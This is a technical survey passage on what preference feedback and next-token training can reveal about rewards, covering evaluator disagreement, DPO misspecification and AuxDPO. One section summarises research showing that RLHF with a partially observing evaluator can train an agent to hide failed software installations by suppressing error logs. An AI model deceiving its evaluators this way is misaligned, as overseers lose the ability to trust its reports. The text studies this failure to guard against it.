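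This works only if the labels reflect the same judgements as the comparisons. Fang and colleagues took the labels from an external reward model or from language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. The fitted scale may therefore reflect the scorer's judgements more than the evaluators'. The method outperformed competing methods on four datasets in which evaluators often disagreed, but only a simulation could show that it recovered the true means and variances.

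Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, at least among choices by the same person. The method ranks such choices by speed and favours reward functions that give faster choices a larger gap in reward between the chosen and rejected options. On synthetic data, it matched the performance of the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83% as many comparisons. A control with shuffled times showed that the improvement came from the times themselves.

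### Evaluators with different preferences

An even split between two answers has at least three explanations. Everyone may be unsure and choose at random, half the evaluators may firmly prefer each answer, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each question by three numbers:

- μ, the share of choices for the first answer minus the share for the second
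- τ, the variance between evaluators in their own average choice, counting the first answer as 1, the second as −1 and no preference as 0
- α, the share of responses that express no real preference

Anonymous forced choices provably determine only μ. The choices are consistent with any α from 0 to 1 − |μ| and, for each α, any τ from 0 to 1 − α − μ². For example, an 80% preference means μ = 0.6, so α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and τ could be as high as 0.64. The theorem assumes that evaluators without a preference pick each answer equally often. If they instead favour whichever answer comes first, for example, μ becomes uncertain too.

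Saravanan and colleagues show that two changes to the questionnaire recover all three numbers. Letting evaluators abstain identifies α. Asking the same person twice identifies τ, because two different people disagree more often than one person changes their choice, and the difference is exactly τ/2. For example, if 80% of choices favour the first answer, two different people disagree 32% of the time. If everyone has the same noisy taste, one person's two choices also differ 32% of the time, but if 80% of people always choose the first answer and the rest always choose the second, one person's choices never differ. The test requires a person's two choices to be independent, so it fails if people remember and repeat their first choice.

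Even these richer data don't always reveal what kinds of evaluators there are. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, all six rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, and nobody abstains or contradicts themselves, so the two populations have the same μ, τ and α for every question. But B is everyone's second choice in the first population, while a third of the people in the second like it least.

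The Bradley–Terry model fitted to either population gives A, B and C equal rewards, although nobody in either population is indifferent between them. Asking each person to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences among evaluators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

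### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Standard RLHF also assumes that evaluators see everything that matters. If they do, and they compare complete sequences of events, their choices determine each sequence's total reward up to a single constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They then consider an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and applies the softmax rule to the expected total reward under that belief.

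In their main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, standard RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where each state always produces the same observation. They compare a policy that seems best to the evaluator but does not earn the most real reward with one that earns the most real reward but does not seem best. The first policy must make the evaluator overestimate its results more than the second does, or give up real reward to make the evaluator underestimate them less.

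Knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly helps, but it may not be enough. Let G list the total reward of every possible course of events, and let the matrix B contain the evaluator's beliefs, with one row for each observation. The choices depend on G only through BG. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, another list G̃ fits the same choices exactly when

B(G̃ − G) = 0 and some reward function produces the totals G̃ − G.

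In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees that log thinks there is a 10% chance of suppression, and the true total reward is 6 in both cases. Totals of 5 without suppression and 15 with it also average 6 at those odds, so they fit every choice the evaluator makes. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could still adopt these totals and train the agent to suppress errors, so this ambiguity, unlike potential shaping, can change which policy is best.

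In a second example, the agent can produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Standard RLHF encourages these logs if the evaluator assumes that no output means the agent skipped the task. The ambiguity disappears in this example because no reward function can produce the one remaining change in totals that the evaluator wouldn't notice. In simulations of four settings from the two examples, a learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices in that setting didn't determine the totals. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals.

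People don't really hold a probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features. The paper mentions an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could attribute the evaluators' approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

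In Lang and Forré's model, each course of events has a list of true feature strengths, and each observation has a list of the strengths that the evaluator believes. The evaluator values both by a weighted sum of the strengths, using the same weights. They prove that feedback determines the value of every course of events if each true list is a linear combination of believed lists. For example, if evaluators think the hand has grasped the ball whenever the hand is near it, their feedback determines only the combined weight of "near" and "grasped". Feedback on one video in which the hand is near the ball but clearly hasn't grasped it would separate the two weights.

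So evaluators don't have to judge every case correctly, as long as the developer knows what they believed and their beliefs vary enough. The developer can also use a broader list of features than the evaluators do, if it can represent everything theirs can and still leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a list from a large AI model's internal representations, but they haven't tested this.

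### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of answers to the same prompt. DPO puts the first term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The implicit reward is the equivalent reward for which Z(x) = 1, so it also does not determine how answers to different prompts compare.

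Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and evaluators prefer the first answer 80% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 80% of the time, and the implicit rewards are 0.470 and −0.916. With β = 0.5, it gives the first answer 94% of the time, and the implicit rewards are 0.316 and −1.070. The difference between the two rewards is 1.386 in both cases.

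We can also calculate the log-ratio separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). *TreeBoN* (2024) uses running sums of these token scores to estimate how good an unfinished answer will be once complete. However, comparisons of complete answers provide information only about total rewards, so they don't determine how the evaluator's reward is divided among the tokens.

### When the policy can't express the reward

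The derivation of DPO assumes that training can change the probability of each answer independently. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) points out that a real model has a few billion weights, while a reward function must score every possible answer to every possible prompt. If no setting of the weights gives the right implicit reward, DPO is fitting too small a class of reward functions.

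Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the policy class cannot represent the reward behind the evaluators' choices, DPO finds the closest fit to those choices, weighting each pair of answers by how often it occurs in the data. Likelihood training likewise finds the closest fit in any class that excludes the true model.

Their example has one prompt and three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can't favour the second answer without making the first less likely than the third. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. We calculate the results for β = 1 when nearly all the comparisons involve the same pair.

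| Pair compared | Implicit rewards, up to a constant | Resulting policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| First and third | 1, −1, 0 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 |
| First and second | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 |
| Second and third | −2, 2, 0 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 2.75 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the first answer is better than the third by 1. It can only fit this difference by raising θ, which makes the best answer the least likely. DPO can also make the model worse when the data is less lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, we calculate that this happens whenever more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the first and third answers.

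Two-stage RLHF avoids this if its reward model is accurate, because it then chooses the best available policy for the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues use this to design a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds a correction δ to the implicit reward of each answer, but allows only corrections that wouldn't change which small adjustment of the policy is best. In the example, these are the corrections that are equal for the first two answers. AuxDPO can then fit the true rewards exactly, with implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Any mix of comparisons that links the three answers leads to the same θ = −0.5/β, which two-stage RLHF also finds for large β.

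In practice, AuxDPO uses one correction for each recorded answer and a penalty for breaking the constraint. A large language model usually has far more weights than there are recorded answers. If the answers' gradients are linearly independent, the exact constraint forces every correction to be zero, so the strength of the penalty must matter a great deal.

AuxDPO scored higher than DPO in tests by Gopalan and colleagues. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a general preference dataset and then gave it multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. After training on questions from the same test, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These scores don't measure how accurately either method recovered the evaluators' reward.

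### Rewards read from next-token training

Developers also train language models on demonstrations, which are texts written by people or other models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and together they determine the next state. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that training a model to predict the next token of these texts is equivalent to IQ-Learn without its penalty or discounting. They conclude that the trained model contains a reward for every token.

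As with any softmax policy, the rewards that fit the trained model differ only in the soft values v that we assign to the states. Setting v = 0 gives the log-policy reward, which here is the token's log-probability. Another approach treats the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, as soft action values and subtracts the soft value of the next state to get the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a supporting theorem that assumes the texts are close to optimal. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the logits must be the soft action values because next-token training and inverse reinforcement learning have the same solutions.

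However, the likelihood again does not determine the level of these values. Adding 100 to every logit at one point in a text raises the extracted reward of the next token by 100 and lowers the previous token's by 100, without changing the training loss. The logits do give a particular v, but it results from the network's design and training rather than the writers' preferences.

If the value after the last token is zero, the shaping terms cancel when the reward is summed over a complete answer. The total is the answer's log-probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt, so every version of the extracted reward ranks complete answers to the same prompt by their probability under the model.

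Probability can be a poor guide to quality. Suppose half of all writers give the same curt reply, and the other half write a careful answer in one of 1,000 equally common wordings. The curt reply's extracted reward is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 higher than each careful answer's, even if every reader would prefer the careful one. This is because the extraction assumes that writers follow the softmax rule, under which a more common answer must have a higher reward.

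*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a related problem, which it calls triviality bias. An agent that maximises the log-probability reward without an entropy bonus tends to produce the most predictable text. The paper corrects for this by comparing a model specialised in one kind of text with a general one, and adjusting the result according to each token's probability.

Li and colleagues noticed that log-probabilities also favour short answers, because each extra token adds a number that is zero or negative. They instead use

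log π(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is the same model halfway through its training. This generally doesn't differ from log π by a shaping term, so it isn't one of the equivalent rewards above. It has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with the half-trained model as the reference. An agent with this reward would behave like the fully trained model if it also paid a penalty, with β = 1, for departing from the half-trained one.

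They also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy's occupancies divided by μ, a measure of how strongly convex the penalty on rewards is. But this error is the distance from the method's own solution, not from the writers' reward. Ordinary next-token training has no such penalty, so μ is zero and the bound places no limit on the error. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) does add a penalty, which links the values of successive states. Like the penalty in IQ-Learn, it can select one of the equivalent rewards, but this doesn't show that the writers had that reward.

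The experiments measured how useful the extracted reward is for further training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with the extracted reward on the same prompts. The resulting models beat the models that were only fine-tuned in head-to-head comparisons and scored higher on a standard test of conversation. The experiments could not check whether the extracted reward matched the demonstration writers' true reward, because the true reward is unknown.

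As an example of the token rewards, they took a correct calculation of overtime pay and changed the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward for the wrong digit was low, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. The reward may penalise arithmetic mistakes, but the wrong digit was also an improbable token because the question had stated the multiplier as 1.2.
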